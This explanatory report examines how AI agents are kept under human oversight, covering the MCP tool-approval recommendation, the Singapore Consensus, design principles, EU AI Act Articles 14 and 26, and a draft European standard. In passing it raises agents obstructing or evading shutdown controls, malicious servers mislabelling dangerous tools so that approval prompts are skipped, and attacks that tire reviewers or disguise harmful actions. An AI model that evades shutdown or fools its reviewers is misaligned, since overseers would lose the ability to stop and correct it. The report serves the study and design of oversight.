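The *Tools* page of the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification tells developers that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call. Applications should also show which tools the model can use, indicate when it uses one, and ask the user for confirmation. The page also says that "the protocol itself does not mandate any specific user interaction model".

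The two statements are compatible, since a "should" allows exceptions, but together they mean that an MCP client can work without ever consulting anyone. The specification also leaves unclear which actions need a prompt. It recommends confirmation for "operations" in one passage and for "sensitive operations" in a later one, and defines neither term.

The first Model Context Protocol specification, from November 2024, has the same recommendation, word for word. It stayed unchanged through the 2025 revisions and is still in the current draft. Meanwhile, agents have gone from doing short tasks to running for days, and OpenAI and Anthropic have stopped expecting users to approve every step.

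The technical parts of the specification have grown a great deal over the same period. One new feature lets a server mark certain inputs so that the client copies them into the header of a web request. Each marked input needs a label that is not empty, contains no control characters and differs from the tool's other labels in more than capitalization. If a label breaks these rules, a client that connects over the web must drop the tool from its list. A badly formed label can therefore make the airline's booking tool unavailable, but a missing confirmation screen does not.

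The July 2026 version also contains a "must" that is nearly impossible to check from outside. Servers can attach notes to a tool describing how it behaves, and clients must treat these notes as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This rule is sensible because without it, a malicious server could label a dangerous tool as harmless and a client might skip the prompt for human approval. But the messages between client and server don't show whether the client relied on the label. A "must" on human approval would be hard to check for the same reason.

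The specification does not explain why human approval is only a recommendation. A likely reason is that many developers want to run agents unattended, for example overnight, and a requirement would make those uses non-compliant.

### Who tests and governs the protocol

MCP has conformance tests, which check whether software follows the specification. In an announcement for a conference talk on the subject, Paul Carleton, one of the protocol's Core Maintainers, describes the July 2026 revision as the first to require such tests for proposed changes (Carleton, 2026). Under MCP's *Conformance tests required for final SEPs*, a proposal that changes the protocol's observable behaviour can't become final until it has a test. The proposal's sponsor must also make sure that a file lists every "must" and "should" in the proposal, each with either a check or a reason it has no check.

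This process doesn't apply to the human-in-the-loop recommendation, which dates from 2024, because the testing requirement is not retroactive. If someone proposed the recommendation again today, they could leave it out of the tests on the ground that it concerns what the client displays, which other software can't observe. Even if someone wrote a test for it, a client that failed would get only a warning, as with every "should".

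The existing tests seem to have the same limits. According to the Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* page, the framework starts a client, connects it to a test server and records the messages. The page lists client tests for the opening exchange, a tool call and logging in. None involves a person approving a call, and no published test appears to cover the recommendation.

Failing a conformance test has consequences for the developers of the Model Context Protocol's official software development kits, the code libraries that others use to build clients and servers. The protocol's *SDK tiers* page ranks these libraries. A library must pass every applicable test to be in the top tier and 80 per cent to be in the second. If its tests keep failing for four weeks, the SDK Working Group can demote it. A travel company can build its booking app on a top-tier library and leave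 out the confirmation screen without affecting the library's rank.

Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. When developers cannot agree on what the specification means, the Core Maintainers decide. Carleton, who works at Anthropic, still has a say. The conformance and tier rules give the maintainers and working groups power over the specification and the official libraries, but no power to penalise an application that fails to ask its users.

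Anthropic controls its own directory of MCP tools. Its 2025 framework requires tools in the directory to meet the company's standards for security, safety and compatibility, so Anthropic can refuse to list one that doesn't. This protects users from some bad servers, but it has little effect on approval prompts, which the client handles.

### Intervention points instead of constant approval

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a report on research priorities in AI safety, produced with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the EU's AI Office. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The tenth, human oversight, is based on the view that as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions, it becomes impossible for people to approve each one.

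The principle instead calls for people to make decisions at defined intervention points, which depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. A person might approve some actions beforehand, monitor others as they happen and review the rest in batches, with AI helping to oversee them. For the Lisbon trip, the agent could search freely and list refundable hotel bookings for review in the evening. It would stop for approval before buying a non-refundable ticket or giving a passport number to an unfamiliar site.

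This is more useful to a designer than MCP's recommendation because it indicates where the person should be. The companion report also cites a Singaporean government framework with four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent and limits set by the user. A tester could check a spending limit of 50 euros quite easily, and could often tell from the fare conditions whether a ticket is refundable, but would need definitions of "high-stakes" and "unusual" before testing those triggers.

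Some products already work this way. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, it requires the user to watch while it works, and it refuses some high-risk tasks.

Bengio and colleagues also recommend that companies relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is reasonable for frequent, similar tasks, where a good record is informative, but riskier for rare ones. Booking 200 cheap train tickets correctly is little evidence of how an agent would handle a family's flights to Australia. OpenAI warned in 2023 that agents can succeed on average and still be unreliable in rare but important cases.

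Limiting human intervention to a few points also lets attackers target those points. The companion report cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks meant to wear reviewers out with prompts or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. A prompt before a payment is therefore useful only if it shows what the agent is actually about to buy.

A separate principle is that people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent should not be able to tamper with the controls. The shutdown mechanism should therefore sit outside the agent's own reasoning. The companion report also describes proposals to group an agent's actions so that a person can undo a whole group at once. This would work well for changes to files but not for the purchase of a non-refundable ticket.

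OpenAI's 2023 paper says that it "could be" an important principle that agents are architecturally incapable of obstructing a shutdown. It adds that making shutdown an agent's primary goal may be infeasible in some situations, such as a life-threatening emergency. Bengio and colleagues overstate this position when they describe the paper as asserting that agents must be architecturally incapable of obstructing a shutdown.

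The Singapore Consensus describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". Its principles could influence standards and laws, especially since some of its contributors work for governments, but it cannot enforce them.

### Whether the principles are too vague

*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a version of the objection that this guidance is not precise enough for engineers or regulators to apply. Its 14 principles explicitly build on Microsoft's 2019 guidelines. Zhu, Wang and colleagues started their literature search from 2019, drew themes from 106 later papers, and compared those themes with Microsoft's guidelines. One principle they added is "Negotiate Shared Control", under which agents should not act unless users can intervene, and users should be able to override them at any point.

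They imagine a sceptical machine-learning researcher who is used to measurable objectives and finds design principles too general to improve an agent. A regulator would also need a definition of shared control before anyone could test for it.

Zhu and colleagues agree that principles alone are insufficient, but argue that principles can define what to measure. They would assess shared control, for example, by whether users can inspect, interrupt, override or redirect what the agent does. With a booking agent, a tester could check whether the user can see the fare and its conditions before the agent pays, stop the agent before the payment goes through, replace the flight it chose, and have it look for a train instead if they change their mind halfway through.

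These checks are a good answer to the charge that shared control can't be tested at all, because a lab could run them on many products and get reproducible results. But someone still has to set the pass mark, such as how many seconds an agent may take to stop, and the paper doesn't propose one. The checks also show only that a control exists and works, not that a busy user would notice the wrong date in time.

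Zhu and colleagues' own evaluation is further from an enforceable test. Three evaluators rated nine products on each principle, from −2 for a violation to +2 for full adherence. ChatGPT averaged 1.14, Claude Code 0.43 and Pine AI, a finance agent, −0.25. These averages cover principles ranging from memory to the use of social cues, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean a user can stop the agent. A design team could learn a lot from the ratings, but a company facing a fine would easily find grounds to dispute them.

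The four checks also leave out what should happen after a person steps in. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) distinguishes an intervention from an emergency stop. An emergency stop shuts the system down until someone restarts it. An intervention changes the system's behaviour for a limited time or a single case, and the system then returns to normal.

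Herrmann's example is the automatic brake assistant in trucks. When cars merge closely in front, the assistant may brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off and forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would suspend it for a set time and signal when it was active again.

The same danger arises when users relax an agent's approval settings. In Codex, a user can approve an action once, or approve that type of action for the current session. Claude Code also offers permissions that persist. If a busy user lets an agent make payments without asking, and the permission has no end date, the agent may still be doing so months later. By Herrmann's reasoning, it is safer for the permission to expire automatically. A standard could require this, and a tester could check it in minutes.

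Herrmann also wants interfaces to show clearly when an intervention begins and ends, let people undo its effects, and keep a record of it. These requirements come from theory and earlier design rules. Herrmann acknowledges that they were not derived from empirical studies and that no complete intervention interface exists yet. The examples are mostly cars, warehouses and smart homes. The requirements are reasonable candidates for a standard on agents, but nobody has shown that they would help people supervise agents.

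Some of the conditions lie outside the interface. Herrmann argues that many employees will dare to reject an AI system's decision only if their organisation supports them. A travel clerk whose manager complains about each delayed booking may not press the stop button, even if it passes every test.

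## Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act turns some of this advice into a legal duty. Companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 will require organisations that use those systems to assign that oversight to someone competent. The fine for breaching either duty can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But both duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, and most AI agents fall outside the high-risk class.

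Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Suppose a software firm sells an agent that reads job applications, scores the candidates, invites the best five to an interview and emails rejections to the rest. The software firm is the provider. A logistics company that uses the agent to hire a warehouse manager is the deployer, and its recruiter, who supervises the agent, is the overseer.

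### What the overseer has to be able to do

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, a high-risk system must be designed, including with "appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Testing before release is therefore not enough, as Mitchell and her co-authors also argued. But Article 14 does not define "effectively" or require anyone to watch the system continuously, so a recruiter who reviews the agent's decisions every evening might satisfy it.

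This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. An agent that rejects older candidates because of their age threatens a fundamental right, while a booking agent that wastes money on a plane ticket rarely would.

Oversight must also be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so an agent that sends rejections by itself needs more oversight than one that only drafts them. The provider can build the measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The software firm could program a delay before the emails go out, or instruct the logistics company to have a recruiter read them first. Instructions cost the provider less, but they work only if the deployer follows them.

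Paragraph 4 lists five things the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". One is to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor how it works. The recruiter should know, for example, that the agent reads scanned CVs poorly, and be able to notice if it suddenly starts rejecting everyone with a foreign degree.

Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, calls this "prevention of automation bias". That overstates the duty, because a warning on the screen might make a recruiter aware of the tendency without preventing it.

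The overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly. The recruiter, for example, must know what a score of 62 measures and whether it differs meaningfully from 65. The overseer must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversal is harder with agents because their output is often an action. The recruiter can reinstate a candidate whom the agent rejected by email, but the candidate may have accepted another job by then.

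The last ability is to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The safe state matters when a task is half finished. If the recruiter stops the hiring agent after it has invited three of the five candidates, somebody needs to know that the other two have not been invited.

A provider can comply if the recruiter is able to override the agent, even if the recruiter never does. None of the five abilities requires the agent to ask before it acts. For nearly all high-risk systems, an approval prompt is only one way to satisfy Article 14. The software firm could instead put outgoing emails in a queue and let the recruiter remove them.

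VDE also writes that providers must build in constraints that the system cannot override, an idea that comes from recital 73 of the Act. A recital explains a law's aims and can guide a court's interpretation, but it creates no duty of its own. Article 14 requires a means of stopping the system but, unlike Microsoft's draft Code, does not expressly forbid the system to work around it. An authority could still reasonably argue that a stop button does not meet the requirement if the agent can evade it.

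### Two people for a face match

Article 14 requires human approval before action only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a camera feed with a database. Under paragraph 5, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

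The requirement that two people separately confirm a match is the most testable part of Article 14. An inspector can ask for the two names and check whether both people confirmed the match before anyone acted on it. It would be harder to tell whether the second person looked at the images or simply agreed with the first, although the word "separately" should make copying the first person's answer a breach.

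The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border authorities are among the most likely users of these systems, and a false match can lead to an arrest, so the Act's strictest oversight rule may not apply where an error would do the most harm.

### The deployer's choice of overseer

Good controls don't help much if the recruiter doesn't understand them or is afraid to use them. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This requirement covers the organisational backing that Herrmann called for, which an interface can't provide. A manager who reprimands the recruiter for every override is arguably withholding both authority and support.

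In the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody specifies who the overseer is or how to enforce the duty. McClune says that in many companies the overseers are experienced staff who lost their jobs to AI and returned as contractors to supervise it. McClune overstates the enforcement problem, because the Act provides for supervisory authorities and fines. But Article 26 does leave the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources, and it sets no limit on the overseer's workload.

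Article 26 doesn't explicitly require that overseers have enough time, which could defeat the purpose of the rule. A trained recruiter with full authority to overrule the agent has little chance of finding its mistakes if they have 300 decisions to check in one morning. "Necessary support" might include enough time, but no court can test that reading until the duty applies. Faas and colleagues also described an effective overseer as attentive and motivated to do the job properly, and Article 26 mentions neither quality.

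Other parts of Article 26 could help an inspector. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must keep any logs they control for at least six months. If the hiring agent's logs record when the recruiter opened and confirmed each decision, an inspector could see that the recruiter approved 300 rejections in ten minutes. An employer must also tell its workers before it uses a high-risk system on them, and must tell candidates that such a system is helping to decide about them.

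### From ethics guidelines to law

Article 14 derives partly from voluntary guidelines, but the Commission's own advisers wrote them. In 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI with 52 members from universities, civil society and industry, including employees of Google, IBM, SAP and Bosch. Its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, made "human agency and oversight" the first of seven requirements.

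The group distinguished a person who can intervene in every decision ("in the loop") from one who monitors the system as it runs ("on the loop") and one who decides whether, when and how to use it ("in command"). It thought that intervening in every decision was often neither possible nor desirable, and OpenAI and Anthropic reached the same conclusion about agents years later. The group wrote that a person in command can also decide not to use a system in a particular situation and can override its decisions, and Article 14 uses very similar wording.

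The guidelines came with a list of questions for developers, which the group revised in 2020 as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. The questions included whether developers had a stop button or another procedure for safely aborting an operation, and whether they had taken precautions against over-reliance on the system. Two of Article 14's five abilities cover the same subjects.

There is direct evidence that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems came from the Expert Group's guidelines. The Commission traced the requirements to the guidelines in its explanatory memorandum to the 2021 proposal for the Act, and recital 27 of the final Act also refers to them.

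According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the Council and Parliament then made several changes to the proposal. Some of them weakened Article 14. The 2021 proposal required the overseer to be able to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, whereas the final text requires a proper understanding of the relevant ones. The final text also adds an exception to the two-person check. Other changes strengthened the oversight requirements. The stop button must now bring the system to a halt in a safe state, and deployers have a binding duty to ensure that the overseer has the necessary competence, training and authority, which the proposal had mentioned in a recital.

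The basic requirement probably did not come from the technology companies' guidelines. The Expert Group's first draft, from December 2018, already included human oversight, and Microsoft, Google and Apple released their lists the following year. Companies could also influence the law through their employees in the group and through the Commission's 2020 consultation on regulating AI, to which 352 companies and business associations responded. Any ideas they contributed this way would be hard to recognise in Article 14, which cites no sources.

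### Microsoft's guidelines beside the law

Microsoft's 18 guidelines and Article 14 overlap considerably, although they have different origins. The table lists understanding and monitoring separately, but Article 14 treats them as a single ability.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Nearest Microsoft guideline | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations | Make clear what the system can do, and how well | Close |
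| Monitor the system and detect anomalies | Notify users about changes | Weak, since it concerns new or updated features, not faults |
| Remain aware of automation bias | None | No counterpart |
| Interpret the output correctly | Make clear why the system did what it did | Close |
| Decline to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Support efficient dismissal and correction | Partial, since neither ensures that a user can reverse an action outside the product |
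| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Provide global controls | No real counterpart, since settings need not halt a task under way |

Article 14 and Microsoft's list overlap most on information and least on control. A designer who followed Microsoft's list would have largely explained the hiring agent to the recruiter, but might not have given the recruiter any way to stop it. This is probably because the Act, unlike Microsoft's list, concerns systems whose mistakes harm someone other than the user, such as the rejected candidate.

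The other 11 guidelines have no counterpart in Article 14. Most of them, such as matching social norms and remembering recent interactions, make a product more pleasant to use but not much easier to supervise. "Scope services when in doubt" is a more serious omission. An agent that can't tell whether a candidate's foreign diploma meets the job's requirements could ask the recruiter, but Article 14 doesn't require it to detect its uncertainty or act on it. The law also omits Microsoft's advice to "update and adapt cautiously", although a recruiter's knowledge of an agent's weaknesses can become out of date as soon as the provider changes the model.

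### An agent that screens job applicants

Article 14 applies to an agent only if the agent is high-risk, which depends on what its provider intends it to do. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, such as those on medical devices. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers specific uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services such as credit.

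The list includes systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so it covers the hiring agent. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a very similar tool, which compares CVs with a job description and produces a ranking such as the "top 5 candidates". The tool is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because they use its rankings as a primary input.

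Under the European Commission's draft, the software firm can't keep its system off the list by adding a human reviewer, because a person's involvement doesn't affect whether a system's purpose is listed. The draft also casts doubt on formal review in another example, a background-check tool that labels applicants "high risk". A person officially reviews each file, but in practice the label heavily influences who advances.

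Dividing the agent into parts wouldn't avoid the high-risk classification either. The firm might sell one module that converts CVs to a standard format, another that scores them and a third that sends the emails, and argue that the first and last are harmless. The Commission would assess the combined system, and its draft expressly applies this approach to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

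An exemption covers systems on the list that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. An AI system that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications chosen by a recruiter would qualify. It would lose the exemption if it chose the qualifications itself or also evaluated the CVs. The exemption never covers profiling, which broadly means the automated evaluation of personal characteristics, so the hiring agent almost certainly cannot use it.

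### A general coding agent

Most agents are not on the list of high-risk systems, so a company can sell an agent that books flights, buys groceries or writes software without complying with Article 14. The classification depends on the agent's purpose, not on how autonomous it is or how much damage it could do. A simple program that ranks CVs for a recruiter is high-risk, while an agent that works unattended for a week and can delete a company's database may not be.

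Lawmakers deliberately chose a closed list of uses. The European Commission says this keeps the rules targeted and spares most systems unnecessary burdens. The Commission can add uses if certain legal conditions are met, and it must review the list every year. A closed list suits software with one job, such as grading exams, better than agents that can do many jobs.

A coding agent is hard to classify. On a narrow reading, it is not high-risk, whatever its customers do with it, because writing software is not a listed use. The Commission's draft supports this reading by equating intended use with the purpose defined by the provider, so a system can't be high-risk under Annex III if that purpose doesn't include a listed use.

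But the draft's general principles support a much broader reading. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. For example, a coding agent can easily open a folder of CVs and write a script to rank them. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertising showed the agent sorting job applications.

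The narrow reading seems stronger for an agent marketed only to programmers than for one sold as an assistant for any office task. The provider of the programming agent does not present it as suitable for everything, whereas office tasks would include recruitment unless the provider excluded it in all its materials. The Commission notes that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, so providers can't be certain of either reading.

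If a provider excludes recruitment and the logistics company uses the coding agent for it anyway, the provider's obligations may shift to the logistics company. According to the European Commission, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on those obligations. The logistics company would then have to ensure that the agent satisfied Article 14, including the stop procedure, even though another company controls the agent's design. Employers who know about this rule have a good reason to avoid such uses.

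The duties of deployers do not apply to individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities, under a provision reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For example, a traveller who tells an agent to book a personal trip to Lisbon does not become legally responsible for overseeing the agent.

Companies that use agents outside the high-risk class have a weaker duty under Article 4 of the Act. Article 4 originally required them to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Since the 2026 amendment, they only have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. A company whose programmers supervise coding agents therefore has to offer some help, such as training, but does not have to meet Article 26's requirement for competent overseers with real authority.

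### When the duties start and who can enforce them

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, such as the hiring agent, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products. The EU published the regulation nine days before the original start date.

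The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), a post on a law firm's blog, adds that the extra months give the standards committee time to publish its work. That work includes the draft European standard on human oversight.

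Many systems will remain exempt for longer. The Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Parliament and Council explain that selling a single unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. The software firm could therefore release its hiring agent in November 2027 and keep selling it without meeting Article 14, as long as it does not change the design significantly. The exemption is less useful for agents than for most products because developers update agents so often, and replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

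Before selling the hiring agent, the software firm will check its own compliance. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an assessment by an outside body. According to VDE, the provider's technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures, so an authority can later compare the firm's claims with the product.

If the software firm built its agent on another company's model, a national market surveillance authority supervises it. If one company developed both the model and the agent, the AI Office, a part of the Commission, generally supervises it under the amended Act. The AI Office can enter business premises, demand access to the system and order changes. A company that ignores such an order can face a further penalty for each day of delay, up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover. National authorities supervise the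 logistics company in both cases, unless it belongs to the same group as the provider.

Fines apply to Article 14 indirectly, through Article 16, which makes providers responsible for the oversight tools that Article 14 requires, according to *Deployer obligations*, a page by the Austrian regulator RTR. Article 99 sets the maximum fine for breaching the provider's obligations in Article 16 at 15 million euros or 3 per cent of turnover, and breaches of Article 26 carry the same maximum. The higher limit normally applies, so a provider with a turnover of 2 billion euros could pay up to 60 million. The lower limit applies to small and medium-sized firms, and the Digital Omnibus extended this to somewhat larger companies. One of these companies with a turnover of 100 million euros would pay at most 3 million.

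Nobody has yet been able to impose such a fine. The European Commission has had powers to enforce other parts of the Act since 2 August 2026, but these concern the providers of the most advanced models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents that autumn. The Commission could not have relied on Article 14 to do so. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has issued guidance on the article, the *Human oversight guideline*, which companies can follow voluntarily until the duty applies.

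## The draft European standard on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems but leaves the technical detail to a European standard. The European standards bodies have not yet adopted that standard, which is still a draft (prEN 18229-3:2026). Public comment closed on 7 October 2026. A software firm that builds its hiring agent to the draft gains no presumption of conformity until the European Commission cites a finished version in the Official Journal.

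The draft is the closest thing so far to a testable version of Article 14. If the Commission cites it, many providers will probably design their systems to meet it.

### How oversight got its own standard

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to develop standards for high-risk AI. The two organisations missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament. A working group on "foundational and societal aspects" in their joint committee, JTC 21, is responsible for the text on oversight.

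Human oversight was originally covered in the same draft as logging and transparency, prEN 18229-1, and the Article 14 guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), still referred to that single document in December 2025. By August 2026 the committee had moved oversight into a separate third part. This should allow the oversight text to proceed even if the other subjects are delayed.

The German standards body DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments for two months, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Each country's standards body collects its own comments. The British body's page for the draft, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, showed four comments in August, early in the comment period.

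StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page on a site that tracks standards work, describes the draft's contents as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance. The word "requirements" means that at least some clauses should be commands, unlike the Model Context Protocol's recommendation on human approval. The draft applies to every sector and mainly addresses organisations that place AI systems on the market, so it is written more for the software firm than for the logistics company that uses the hiring agent.

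### What the draft covers

DIN sells the full draft for 105.20 euros or more, but anyone can read the table of contents. Its headings show which subjects the committee wants to regulate, but not how strictly. The comparison table lists the headings beside Article 14.

| Subject in the draft | Nearest part of Article 14 | What the heading adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scenarios, reaction timeframe and choice of measures | Paragraphs 2 and 3, on reducing risks and matching oversight to them | Time as a factor |
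| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | Paragraph 3, on building in measures where feasible | A separate clause for systems too fast for people |
| Overload and conflict | None | Limits on what an overseer can handle |
| Retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring | Paragraphs 1, 3 and 4(a), on oversight during use and monitoring | Three categories of measure |
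| Measures carried out by the deployer | Paragraph 3(b) | Conditions, and limitations on residual risk |
| Automation bias | Paragraph 4(b), on awareness | Testing |
| Interpretation of outputs | Paragraph 4(c) | Training material |
| Disregard, override and reverse | Paragraph 4(d) | A separate clause for each |
| Transition to a safe state | Paragraph 4(e), on stopping the system | Little, since Article 14 already mentions a safe state |
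| Review of biometric matches | Paragraph 5, on confirmation by two people | Technical blocking, and independence of the reviewers |

The reaction timeframe may be the most useful addition. Article 14 sets no limit on how long an overseer can take to respond. If the hiring agent emails a rejection one minute after scoring a candidate, and the recruiter checks its decisions every evening, the recruiter can't prevent a wrongful rejection, however good the controls are. A provider that had to compare the two intervals would either delay the emails or admit that the recruiter only reviews rejections after they are sent.

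For some systems, no realistic delay would give a person enough time to intervene. The draft has a clause on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and these cases matter a great deal for fast-moving agents. Judging by its heading, the clause could require the provider to slow the agent down or restrict its tools, or it could let the provider document the problem and carry on.

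The clause on "overload" could fill the gap that Articles 14 and 26 leave on workload. If the final version sets a numerical limit, such as 40 decisions an hour, an inspector can compare it with the logs. A requirement that providers only take overload into account may not help an overworked recruiter.

### No general category for approval

The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered measures and continuous monitoring. With the hiring agent, retrospective review could mean the recruiter reads the day's rejections in the evening. An alert-triggered measure could warn the recruiter when the agent suddenly starts rejecting everyone with a foreign degree. Under continuous monitoring, the recruiter would watch the agent's decisions as it makes them.

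None of the three categories is approval before a consequential action, which is the main safeguard in OpenAI's and Anthropic's guidance for agents. An alert could serve the same purpose if the agent waited for an answer, and the clauses may well mention approval somewhere. But only the part on biometric identification has a heading about withholding output until a person has reviewed it ("Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs"). The draft therefore seems to follow Article 14 closely on this point.

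AESIA takes a stricter view. Its guide, which came out of Spain's pilot scheme for testing the Act's rules with companies, uses two examples: an insulin pump and a system that decides how much aid to give families in need. In both, a person must validate what the system proposes before it takes effect. AESIA generally recommends this for high-risk uses, even when there are many actions to check. It is wary of relying on later correction because harm to people's rights may be hard to reverse.

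AESIA uses the term "human-on-the-loop" for later correction. The Commission's expert group had used it for a person who monitors a system while it runs, so a company that promises a "human on the loop" could mean either.

If the final standard accepts retrospective review for a benefits system and the Commission cites the standard, the provider can rely on it and ignore the non-binding preference for prior approval in AESIA's guide. AESIA intends to update the guide as the standards develop, so the difference between the guide and the draft may not last.

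The draft appears more detailed than the law on biometric systems. It has a clause on mechanisms to keep the people who confirm a match independent of each other. For instance, an interface could hide the first reviewer's answer until the second has decided.

### Testing an undo function

The draft's clause on reversal shares a page with the text on override and the transition to a safe state, so it covers every kind of high-risk system in less than a page. To check whether a recruiter can undo the hiring agent's rejections, a tester would need a defined function, a time limit and a pass mark.

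The function is hard to define. The software can set a candidate's status back to "under consideration" and send a correction, but it can't remove the rejection from the candidate's inbox or memory. If another candidate has taken the last interview slot, changing the status won't get the rejected candidate an interview. The tester has to know which of these effects the recruiter must be able to undo, and whether sending an apology counts as undoing them.

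AESIA's guide requires that a person who supervises a fully automated action afterwards be able to reverse it. The system should also record what it proposed or did and what the person finally did. A tester could reverse a job candidate's rejection and check that both entries appear in the log. That would confirm that the software registered the reversal, although the candidate might still not get an interview.

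A time limit has to cover both how long the recruiter has to undo a rejection and how quickly the reversal takes effect once requested. If the company fills its interview slots within a day, the second day of a 48-hour window is useless. AESIA's guide sets neither limit. It requires a way to deactivate the system "immediately" but does not specify a maximum time in seconds. The draft's clause on reaction time would be a sensible place to derive such limits from the harm they are meant to prevent.

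The pass mark determines how many failures are acceptable. Suppose a tester reverses 100 rejections and all 100 reversals work. If the true failure rate were 3 per cent, a run like that would still happen about one time in 20:

$0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$

The test therefore gives reasonable confidence only that fewer than about 3 per cent of reversals fail, assuming that the trials are independent and resemble real use. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, the tester would need about 300 successes in a row. A standard has to specify what failure rate is acceptable, and a rate that is acceptable for a job interview may not be for a medical device.

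The test makes no sense for some actions. For example, nobody can take back insulin once a patient has injected it, so AESIA has a doctor check the dose first. A good standard would identify such actions and require a different safeguard for them.

In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission listed criteria for reviewing harmonised standards. The text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and make compliance objectively verifiable. A clause that required reversal only "where appropriate" would probably fail these criteria. When the Commission reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act in February 2025, one of the main problems it found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

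### Testing the overseer

A working undo function helps little if the recruiter never notices the mistake. Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but the draft standard has a clause on testing for it.

AESIA describes a way to run such a test. The provider builds a "forced error" mode, in which the system produces some wrong outputs by design. The deployer uses it before launch and in staff training to see whether the people in charge catch the errors. In the insulin example, the system proposes a dose that doesn't suit the patient's abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the error, mark it and enter the correct dose. The mode works only in a test environment, because a planted error in real use could injure someone.

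This is a much better check than an on-screen warning because it measures what people do. A company could plant 20 bad rejections among 300 decisions and count how many its recruiter finds. But AESIA doesn't specify how many errors to plant, how obvious they should be or how many a competent overseer must catch. Almost anyone would pass if the errors were easy enough. People who know they are being tested are also likely to be more alert than usual, so the results probably overstate how well they catch errors in their normal work.

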